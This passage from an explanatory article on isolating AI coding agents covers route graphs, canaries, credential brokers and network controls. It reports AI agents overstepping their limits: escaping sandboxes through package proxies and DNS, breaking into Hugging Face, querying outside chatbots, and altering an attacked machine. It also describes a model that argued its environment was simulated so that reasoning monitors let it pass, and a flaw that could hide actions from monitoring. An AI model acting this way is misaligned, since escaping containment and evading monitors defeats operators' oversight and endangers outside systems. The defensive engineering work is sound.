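| Workspace → reading the cache | Setup loads components from it |
| Token → hosting account | The account accepts the token, and the proxy forwards the request |
| Package proxy → internet | The proxy fetches any address |
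| Shared folder → editor | The editor runs tasks defined there |
| Editor → laptop account | The editor has the developer's rights |
| Laptop account → hosting keys | The account can read them |
| Laptop account → agent profile | The account can read and change it |
| Hosting keys → hosting account | The account accepts the keys |
| Hosting account → production database | The account can copy or delete it |
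| Hosting account → backups | The account can copy or delete them |
| Changing the cache → workspace | An altered component would run there |
| Changing the cache → other users' runs | An altered component would run there too |

The developer gives the cache two nodes because one would produce a false alarm. The workspace can read the cache, and other users' runs load components from it, so a single node would make the workspace appear to have a route to those runs, even though reading a component doesn't change what anyone else receives. The same split is useful for a read-only mount, since an agent that can only read a folder can't plant a task there for the editor.

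The search then goes as follows:

| Distance from the workspace | What the search adds |
|---|---|
| 1 edge | Token, shared folder, package proxy, reading the cache |
| 2 edges | Hosting account, internet, editor |
| 3 edges | Production database, backups, laptop account |
| 4 edges | Hosting keys, agent profile |

The search stops here because the keys lead only to the hosting account, which it has already found. R(W) includes everything except changing the cache and other users' runs, so it includes production, the backups and the developer's laptop account.

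The search records only the first route it finds to each node, so its route to production goes through the token. A developer who read only that route might delete the token and assume production could no longer be reached. If the token is removed and the search is run again, it still reaches production, now six edges away, through the shared folder, the editor, the laptop account, the hosting keys and the hosting account.

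### The smallest set of changes

Deleting edges one at a time and searching again works, but it can be slow. The developer could instead look for the minimum cut, which is the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the workspace to production.

In the booking example, both routes end with the edge from the hosting account to the production database, so cutting it would block both. But the company runs its live program from that account and needs the edge, so the developer marks it as one that must stay and looks for the smallest cut among the other edges.

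That cut has two edges, one from each route. The shorter route has two removable edges and the longer one has five, which gives ten possible pairs. By Menger's theorem, the smallest cut has as many edges as the largest number of routes that share no removable edge. Once the developer has found two such routes, they know that no single change can close both.

The ten pairs protect production equally well but differ in which other assets they protect. If the developer removes the token from the code and the hosting keys from the laptop, the agent can still reach the laptop account and the agent profile. Removing the token and the shared folder also protects the account and the profile. The developer should therefore repeat the search for every asset, then weigh the drawbacks of each change before choosing.

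The graph can also miss routes, because some edges depend on two things. The token, for example, is useful only to an agent that can also connect to the hosting company. If the developer leaves the token in the code but limits the proxy to package registries and takes the hosting keys off the laptop, both routes seem closed. But the agent still has a route to production that wasn't in the original graph, because it can read the token, and the laptop still runs tasks from the shared folder and has its own internet connection.

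Redrawing the graph after the change would reveal this, because the developer would have to check again who could use the token. It would be safer to replace the token with one that works only on staging, since it then wouldn't matter where the agent used it.

### Negative tests and canaries

A graph based only on documents repeats any mistakes in them. A graph of Anthropic's exercises drawn from their prompts would have had no edge to the internet.

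A negative test attempts something that ought to fail. The team can write one for each edge it deliberately left out of the graph, such as opening a public website, reading a file outside the shared folder or looking up the production database with the workspace's token. The tests need to run inside the workspace with the same image, account, mounts and credentials that the agent will have. They should make harmless requests. To find out whether the token works with the hosting company, a test can ask for a list of the production databases instead of trying to delete one.

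Rashidi describes SandboxEval, a published set of tests of this kind. The tests check whether an open-source framework for AI safety evaluations allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access while it runs untrusted code.

When a team tests a workspace by requesting a public website from inside it, the request may fail because the website is down or the test program is missing, and the team could mistake this for isolation. Each test that expects a request to fail should therefore be paired with a request that should succeed, such as opening the same website from a computer known to be online. The team should also confirm that the agent can still do its permitted work, because a broken workspace would pass every test that expects a failure.

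A canary is a harmless marker that the team puts where the agent should not reach, such as a file containing a unique random phrase or a dummy key that opens nothing. If the phrase appears in the agent's output, or somebody tries the key, the team has found a route. If the team uses a different phrase in each place, it can also tell which asset the agent reached.

A canary that goes unread is weaker evidence than one that is read, because the agent may have had a route and no reason to use it, or may have read other files in the same folder. A test program should therefore try to read each canary before the real work starts. The canaries can then stay in place to catch anything the test missed.

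### A small example, DreamBench-SWE

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) reports checks like these on a benchmark that tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. An agent that found the answer files on the host could pass without remembering anything, so those files needed protecting.

An audit of Singh's first run found that agents could read beyond their task folder, and that the model used as a judge could run from the main project folder, which put the hidden tests and reference solutions within reach. Singh stopped using those results as positive evidence and reran the benchmark in containers.

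Each agent's new container had two mounts. One was the current task's folder, which the agent could change, and the other was a read-only copy of the settings and login material that the agent program needed to call its model. If the container wasn't available, the run recorded a failure instead of continuing without isolation.

Singh then ran three tests of the containers' isolation, starting them from the host, and all three passed. The agent's container couldn't see the host's user folders, the project, the hidden tests, the reference solutions or the file describing the tasks. Neither the agent nor the judge could read a planted canary, and both still worked. Singh also recorded the exact mounts and network policy so others could check what the tests covered.

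The answer files were outside the containers' filesystems, but Singh does not claim that the network was isolated. The containers needed a connection to call the model, and the only restriction on using it for anything else was an instruction in the prompt, so an agent could in principle have reached outside systems. The login material would also appear in a graph as a credential the agent could read.

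Singh warns that the answers still exist on the host, so a mount added later for debugging could expose them again. The three tests would then need repeating. An automatic scan for leaked answers flagged some records, but Singh traced the flags to text the agents were allowed to see and found no evidence that the agents had read the hidden files.

### Asking an agent to look

Scripts test the connections somebody thought of. A capable agent may find others, as models did when they discovered four unintended routes during the development of SandboxEscapeBench. Anthropic recommends having the model under evaluation search for weaknesses first, by studying the configuration and then trying to escape. The model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise it closely. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access and ideally inside a second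 sandbox.

It also advises partners to do this at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If an agent finds a particular route in one run out of 1,000, ten trial runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Over 1,000 real runs, the chance that at least one agent finds it is about 63%.

Anthropic also recommends confirming beforehand that the task is possible, because agents often look for other approaches when a target is offline. The January incident suggests testing how the agent stops as well, because that model's task became impossible only after the run had started, and its attempts to leave didn't work.

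### What to check when the run ends

Before deleting the workspace, the team should check everything that will outlive it for changes since the agent started. For the booking program, this means checking the whole shared folder, including files that Git ignores, and the hosting account's record of who used which credential, and looking for new accounts, tokens and scheduled jobs. Deleting the workspace first would destroy some evidence, such as files that explain a strange request in a log.

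This kind of comparison might have helped OpenAI, because an agent left a file in Artifactory more than two months before any agent controlled the service.

The best records for finding routes are ones that the agent doesn't write. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that its environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted that argument. A network log would have listed the connections to PyPI.

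When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Starting with a simple rule makes sense because it takes little enough computing power to run on every transcript, and nothing written in a transcript can persuade it to change its result.

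### Routes that the search will miss

A team draws only the edges it knows about, so its graph leaves out unknown flaws in permitted services. In early 2026, a careful graph of OpenAI's research environment would probably have shown Artifactory leading only to package registries. Testing might not have corrected the graph, because agents at first failed to get out through the rebuilt service and then succeeded within two days.

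One partial remedy is to run a second search that assumes the agent controls every service it can send requests to. In the booking example, this adds an edge from the workspace to changing the cache, which leads to other users' runs, so the agent can now reach everything in the graph. The second search greatly overstates the likely danger, but comparing it with the first shows what is safe only if a service has no serious flaws. In this example, that is the other customers' data.

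Permissions can also change after the test. A colleague may widen the token's scope, or the developer may sign in to a hosting tool while the agent is working. Agents can make changes themselves. In the January incident, according to SC Media, the model changed settings on the machine it had attacked so that the machine would be easier to access. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for test results to become outdated before a run ends.

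Short runs reduce this problem, and so does repeating the negative tests during long runs. Anthropic has added a monitor that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so it can respond to a connection that didn't exist when the run began.

The search can also miss assets that aren't on the list. Nobody preparing a fictional exercise would have listed the security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package, and the model didn't know the company existed. Treating the whole internet as one asset deals with this case, because any working connection to it then counts as exposure. But the team still has to list its own assets. If the booking company keeps a weekly copy of its customer records in a storage account that the developer left off the list, the search won't report the copy as exposed, even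 if the token opens the account.

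## How can the routes be closed, and at what cost?

The booking program's developer now knows most of the routes out of the workspace, and has five kinds of remedy to choose from.

| What the remedy does | In the booking program | Does it close the route? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the route | Cancel the hosting token | Yes |
| Narrows what can pass | Let the proxy fetch only from package registries | Only for assets that the remaining traffic can't reach |
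| Requires a separate decision | Ask a person before deleting the production database | No, but the agent can't use the route alone unless it can also supply the approval |
| Detects use | Raise an alarm when somebody tries a dummy key | No |
| Makes damage reversible | Keep backups in an account that production can't change | No, and it can't undo a leak |

Only removing or narrowing a route can close it. The other remedies still matter because a team rarely finds every route and has to limit the damage from those it missed. But an alarm helps only if a person or program acts on it. OpenAI's staff had an alarm on 27 June and let the run continue.

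### Files in and files out

With a shared folder, the agent and the laptop use the same files. Instead, a program on the host can copy the files the task needs into the workspace before the run starts. The agent changes only the copies, and nothing it writes appears on the laptop, so the editor there can't run it.

The copy includes any secrets in the original. A Git project also carries its history, so if the colleague ever saved the hosting token there, deleting it from the current settings file doesn't remove it from older versions. The developer should cancel the token at the hosting company too. Copying also makes it harder to work alongside the agent, because the developer can't watch the edits appear and has to merge the two versions if both have changed the same file.

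The repair still has to get back to the laptop. With controlled export, a program outside the workspace collects the results. It accepts only the kinds of file the task should produce, such as source code in certain folders, and rejects links, Git settings, editor tasks and installed packages. A person reads the accepted files before they reach the laptop. The developer should run the tests in another disposable workspace, because running them on the laptop would run the agent's code there.

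Rashidi describes a related design called YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that these frameworks routinely offered a choice between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval. YoloFS instead stages the agent's changes to make their effects visible, and keeps snapshots for correcting mistakes.

Export depends on a reviewer, who can miss a harmful line in an ordinary source file. Export also works badly for results that people can't easily read, such as an update that changes thousands of lines. The collecting program also has to open files the agent made, which is how an attacker got Hugging Face's workers to run commands.

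### Credentials and accounts

A short-lived credential for one task limits what the agent can do and for how long. When the run starts, the hosting company might issue a token that works only on staging and expires after an hour. An agent that found this token in a file months later couldn't use it. PORTICO, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it.

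Giving a token a short life does little to limit what an agent can do in its current run. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-hour token with the same scope would have left plenty of time. Long runs also need a program to renew the token, and the team has to protect that program too. A token's scope can't be narrower than the service allows, which was one of the problems at PocketOS.

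A credential broker keeps the key out of the workspace. The agent requests a named operation, such as restarting the staging program. The broker checks the request against a list, makes the call with its own key and returns the result. Anthropic's GitHub proxy works similarly. A stricter broker fills in the important details itself, so "restart staging" always refers to the same machine and the agent can't substitute production's name.

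The agent can't steal the broker's key, but it can still request any operation on the broker's list. If one operation is broader than its author realised, the broker becomes another of Hardy's confused deputies. Somebody also has to write and maintain every operation. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault will often need one that nobody foresaw, and the work then stops until a person adds it.

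A separate production account protects live data even if somebody gives a staging token too much scope. The booking company would open another hosting account for production, with its own logins and keys, so staging credentials wouldn't work there. Anything with access to both accounts still connects them, including a laptop that holds keys to both and the system that moves tested code into production.

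The company would also have two sets of users and bills to manage, and some faults would be harder to reproduce. If the double booking happens only with certain real reservations, somebody would have to copy those reservations without the customers' personal details, or invent records that cause the same error.

### An identity and a cache for each run

An operator can create a new login for each workspace and cancel it when the run ends, instead of sharing one login among many runs, as OpenAI did. The package store can then give each run a private area, record which run did what, and block one run without stopping the others.

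A cache can work similarly. Every run reads a common base that only a trusted build job can change. Each run writes its own additions to a private layer, which the system deletes with the workspace.

These identities help only if the service checks them on every request. When OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in July, they used requests that needed no login, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so a separate login for each run wouldn't have stopped them. Separate identities also wouldn't stop an altered component in the common base from reaching every run. Private caches take more time and storage because runs can't reuse each other's downloads. Agents that should cooperate also need an approved way to do so.

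### Two network controls

OpenAI's design has two independent network controls, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster, and a connection goes through only if both allow it. OpenAI also wants to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

If two controls each wrongly permit one forbidden connection in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one in 10,000 will get past both. If both use the same faulty allowlist, the figure stays at one in 100. The second control is therefore most useful when the people who configure it did not configure the first and work from different information.

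Both controls must still allow access to the package proxy if the agent is to install anything during the run. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends blocking proxy functions that a program installing packages never uses, such as administration and token renewal, and letting the proxy connect only to the registries it serves. It also recommends alerts for unusual behaviour, such as connections that stay open or large outbound data transfers.

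Limiting the proxy's outbound connections would probably have done most to keep OpenAI's agents off the wider internet. But something outside Artifactory would have had to enforce the limit, because the agents eventually controlled Artifactory. With two controls, developers need both updated whenever a project needs a new destination, and blocked connections take longer to diagnose.

### Deletion protection and backups

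Deletion protection stops a hosting service from deleting a database until somebody turns the protection off. Turning it off has to require a credential that the agent can't reach, or the agent may turn it off and try the deletion again.

Backups need the same separation. An account that another person controls can use read-only access to production to copy the data into its own storage. Production's credentials don't work there, so an agent that holds them can destroy the original data but not the copies.

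Neither measure helps with leaked data, and restoring last night's copy loses today's bookings. Backups can also reproduce damage that nobody has noticed, so the company has to keep older versions. This makes it harder to delete data, for example when a customer asks the company to erase their records. The company also has to protect the backup account, because it holds another full copy of the customer data.

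Rashidi describes two research systems that can undo an agent's work. DeltaBox can return an agent to a saved state in a few milliseconds, and the other system reversed actions successfully every time in its own evaluation. However, restoring a sandbox doesn't bring back a database the agent deleted at a hosting company.

### The booking program, repaired

The developer is considering two plans. The first closes both routes near the workspace by cancelling the token and replacing the shared folder with copied inputs and reviewed exports. The second leaves the workspace unchanged and has the hosting service require a person's approval before anyone deletes the production database or its backups.

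To compare them, the developer runs the search again. For the approval plan, copying and deleting need separate nodes, because approval blocks only deletion.

| Asset | Cut both routes near the workspace | Require approval at the production service |
|---|---|---|
| Production database | Out of reach | The agent can copy it but not delete it alone |
| Backups | Out of reach | The agent can copy them but not delete them alone |
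| Laptop account, hosting keys and agent profile | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Internet | Within reach through the proxy | Within reach through the proxy |
| Other users' runs | Out of reach unless the cache has a flaw | Out of reach unless the cache has a flaw |

The original search reached 12 items. After the two cuts, it reaches only the package proxy, the internet and the readable cache. Limiting the proxy to package registries would also remove the rest of the internet from this list. If the only change is to require approval, the search still reaches all 12, although the agent can now only copy the database and backups. It may also be able to change individual bookings, because the hosting company can't ask for approval every time the live program updates one.

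Cutting the routes protects more assets than requiring approval at the hosting company, but only from this workspace. If the colleague starts another agent next week with a shared folder and a new token, production is exposed again. The approval requirement applies to every agent, script and person using the account.

The approval has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach. In the unchanged workspace, the agent can access the developer's laptop account, so it might be able to answer a confirmation prompt in the laptop's browser. A prompt on the developer's phone would be safer.

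The two cuts also leave one route open on purpose. The reviewed repair goes to the laptop and later into production, where it runs with the booking program's access to the database. If the reviewer misses a line that erases old bookings, neither plan will stop it. The company could close this route only by never using the repair, so it has to rely on review, tests and backups.

Cancelling the token is the obvious first step. It takes minutes, but staging will stop updating automatically until the colleague gives it a new credential stored outside the code. Giving up the shared folder changes the developer's daily work more. Even after closing both routes, requiring approval to delete the production database is still worth adding, because it creates little extra work for a company that rarely does so.

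### OpenAI's repairs after July

OpenAI combined several of these remedies. It required micro-VMs, removed Artifactory from the affected environment, and began removing other shared services that might be vulnerable. It also began reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them. It is adding canaries and using its own models to test the boundaries regularly. OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, and designed the other layers to contain them if that happens.

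The work disrupted research and training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had yet to move to the new environment.

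OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of what models do and how they reason. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different incident.

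### The September event and the pause

On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. OpenAI meant it to use only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent looked for other ways to get an answer and got past the filter on domain name lookups. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it then sent questions to a public chatbot.

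OpenAI admits in its statement that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain access.

That second assumption held. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing it soon afterwards. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

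OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocking at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types. It decided not to resume training that model, even though the training process had already penalised the behaviour.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a statement in which OpenAI blames unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in its own services.

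OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the event. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or easy to notice.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying cause since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security problem. But no new version had come out since, so even a team that installed every release promptly would have had the flaw.

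On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI now runs its most advanced training and most evaluations without live internet access. It plans to continue until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards must achieve. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another round of testing with researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still uses sandboxing as the main heading for its controls during research.

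### What researchers have tested together

OpenAI's agents attacked many layers at once, so the published results don't show how much each layer contributed. Academic papers usually have the opposite problem of testing one mechanism by itself. Rashidi's July 2026 survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none compares its mechanism with one from the other group on a shared benchmark.

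An operator therefore can't learn from these papers whether limited permissions would stop attacks that a sandbox misses, or only those it already stops. One access-control system, which checks each tool call against fixed rules before the agent can make it, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. But its author assumed that attackers hadn't compromised the software enforcing the policy, and a separate isolation layer ought to contain that kind of failure.

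Some projects combine several checks. One used three measures against flaws that arise when a file or web page changes between being checked and being used, and reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8%. Another, Agent-Sentry, combines three checks on an agent's actions. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, so it would interfere with about one harmless run in 20.

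None of the isolation or access-control papers retested its defence against the workarounds that defeated most lists of forbidden commands. Human oversight is also poorly covered. One paper in the survey finds that academic studies barely cover the controls companies use, including approval prompts and limited permissions.

Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't determine whether it should use a permission it legitimately has. A study of about 7,500 runs measured how often agents took actions that nobody had requested. The rate for Claude Code rose from zero to 17.1% when the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do. Including that statement takes almost no effort, so operators should do it, but it doesn't close a route. No access-control paper in the survey measures how many of these unrequested actions its system would prevent.

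Rashidi's search wasn't exhaustive, so joint tests may exist outside the 39 papers. Rashidi proposes testing a few isolation and access-control systems against SandboxEscapeBench or a similar benchmark, first separately and then together. Until somebody does, the argument for using both is mostly that they have different weaknesses. A sandbox can't stop the hosting company from accepting a token, and flaws in the host's kernel remain even if the token's permissions are narrow.

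### Disconnecting the agent or moving it to the cloud

OpenAI's offline environment shows that disconnected agents can still do a good deal of work. Agents there keep their browsers, computer tools and coding environments, and practise searching on web pages that OpenAI had indexed and stored. But building such an environment takes effort, and the stored pages can't answer every question. In September, the agent began testing its network after its offline searches failed.

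Disconnection therefore works better if the agent will stop when it can't finish a task. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The new environment still has some connections, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor the experiments. An operator who adopts a similar design has to include any such connections in the inventory.

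Supplying packages beforehand is enough for most repairs to existing code, but not for work that depends on live services. For example, an agent can't use stored pages to find out why a payment company has just started rejecting requests.

An operator can sometimes split such work between two agents. A browsing agent with no private data or keys collects the information, and an offline coding agent uses it. Malicious instructions in the collected pages could still corrupt the code, but the coding agent would have no connection through which to leak it.

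Moving the workspace to the cloud closes a different set of routes, because a cloud workspace has no access to the developer's shared folder, Docker service or saved logins unless somebody connects them. In the booking example, this would close the longer route to production, which runs through the laptop. The shorter route would stay open if the copied code still contained the token and the workspace could connect to the hosting company.

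If a vendor hosts the workspace, the company has to send the vendor its code and trust it to keep customers apart. A mistake by the vendor could expose many customers, while a mistake on one laptop usually affects fewer people. Running the agent locally makes it easier to use office equipment and internal services, but the agent can misuse those connections. Running it locally also doesn't keep the code private if the model runs on another company's servers.

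For the booking repair, a cloud workspace is probably the safer choice once the developer has cancelled the token. The laptop holds keys to the whole hosting account, and the repair needs only the program's code and some invented bookings. A hospital whose agent has to work with patient records might reasonably choose a separate local computer with no personal logins, and a model that runs on the hospital's own machines.
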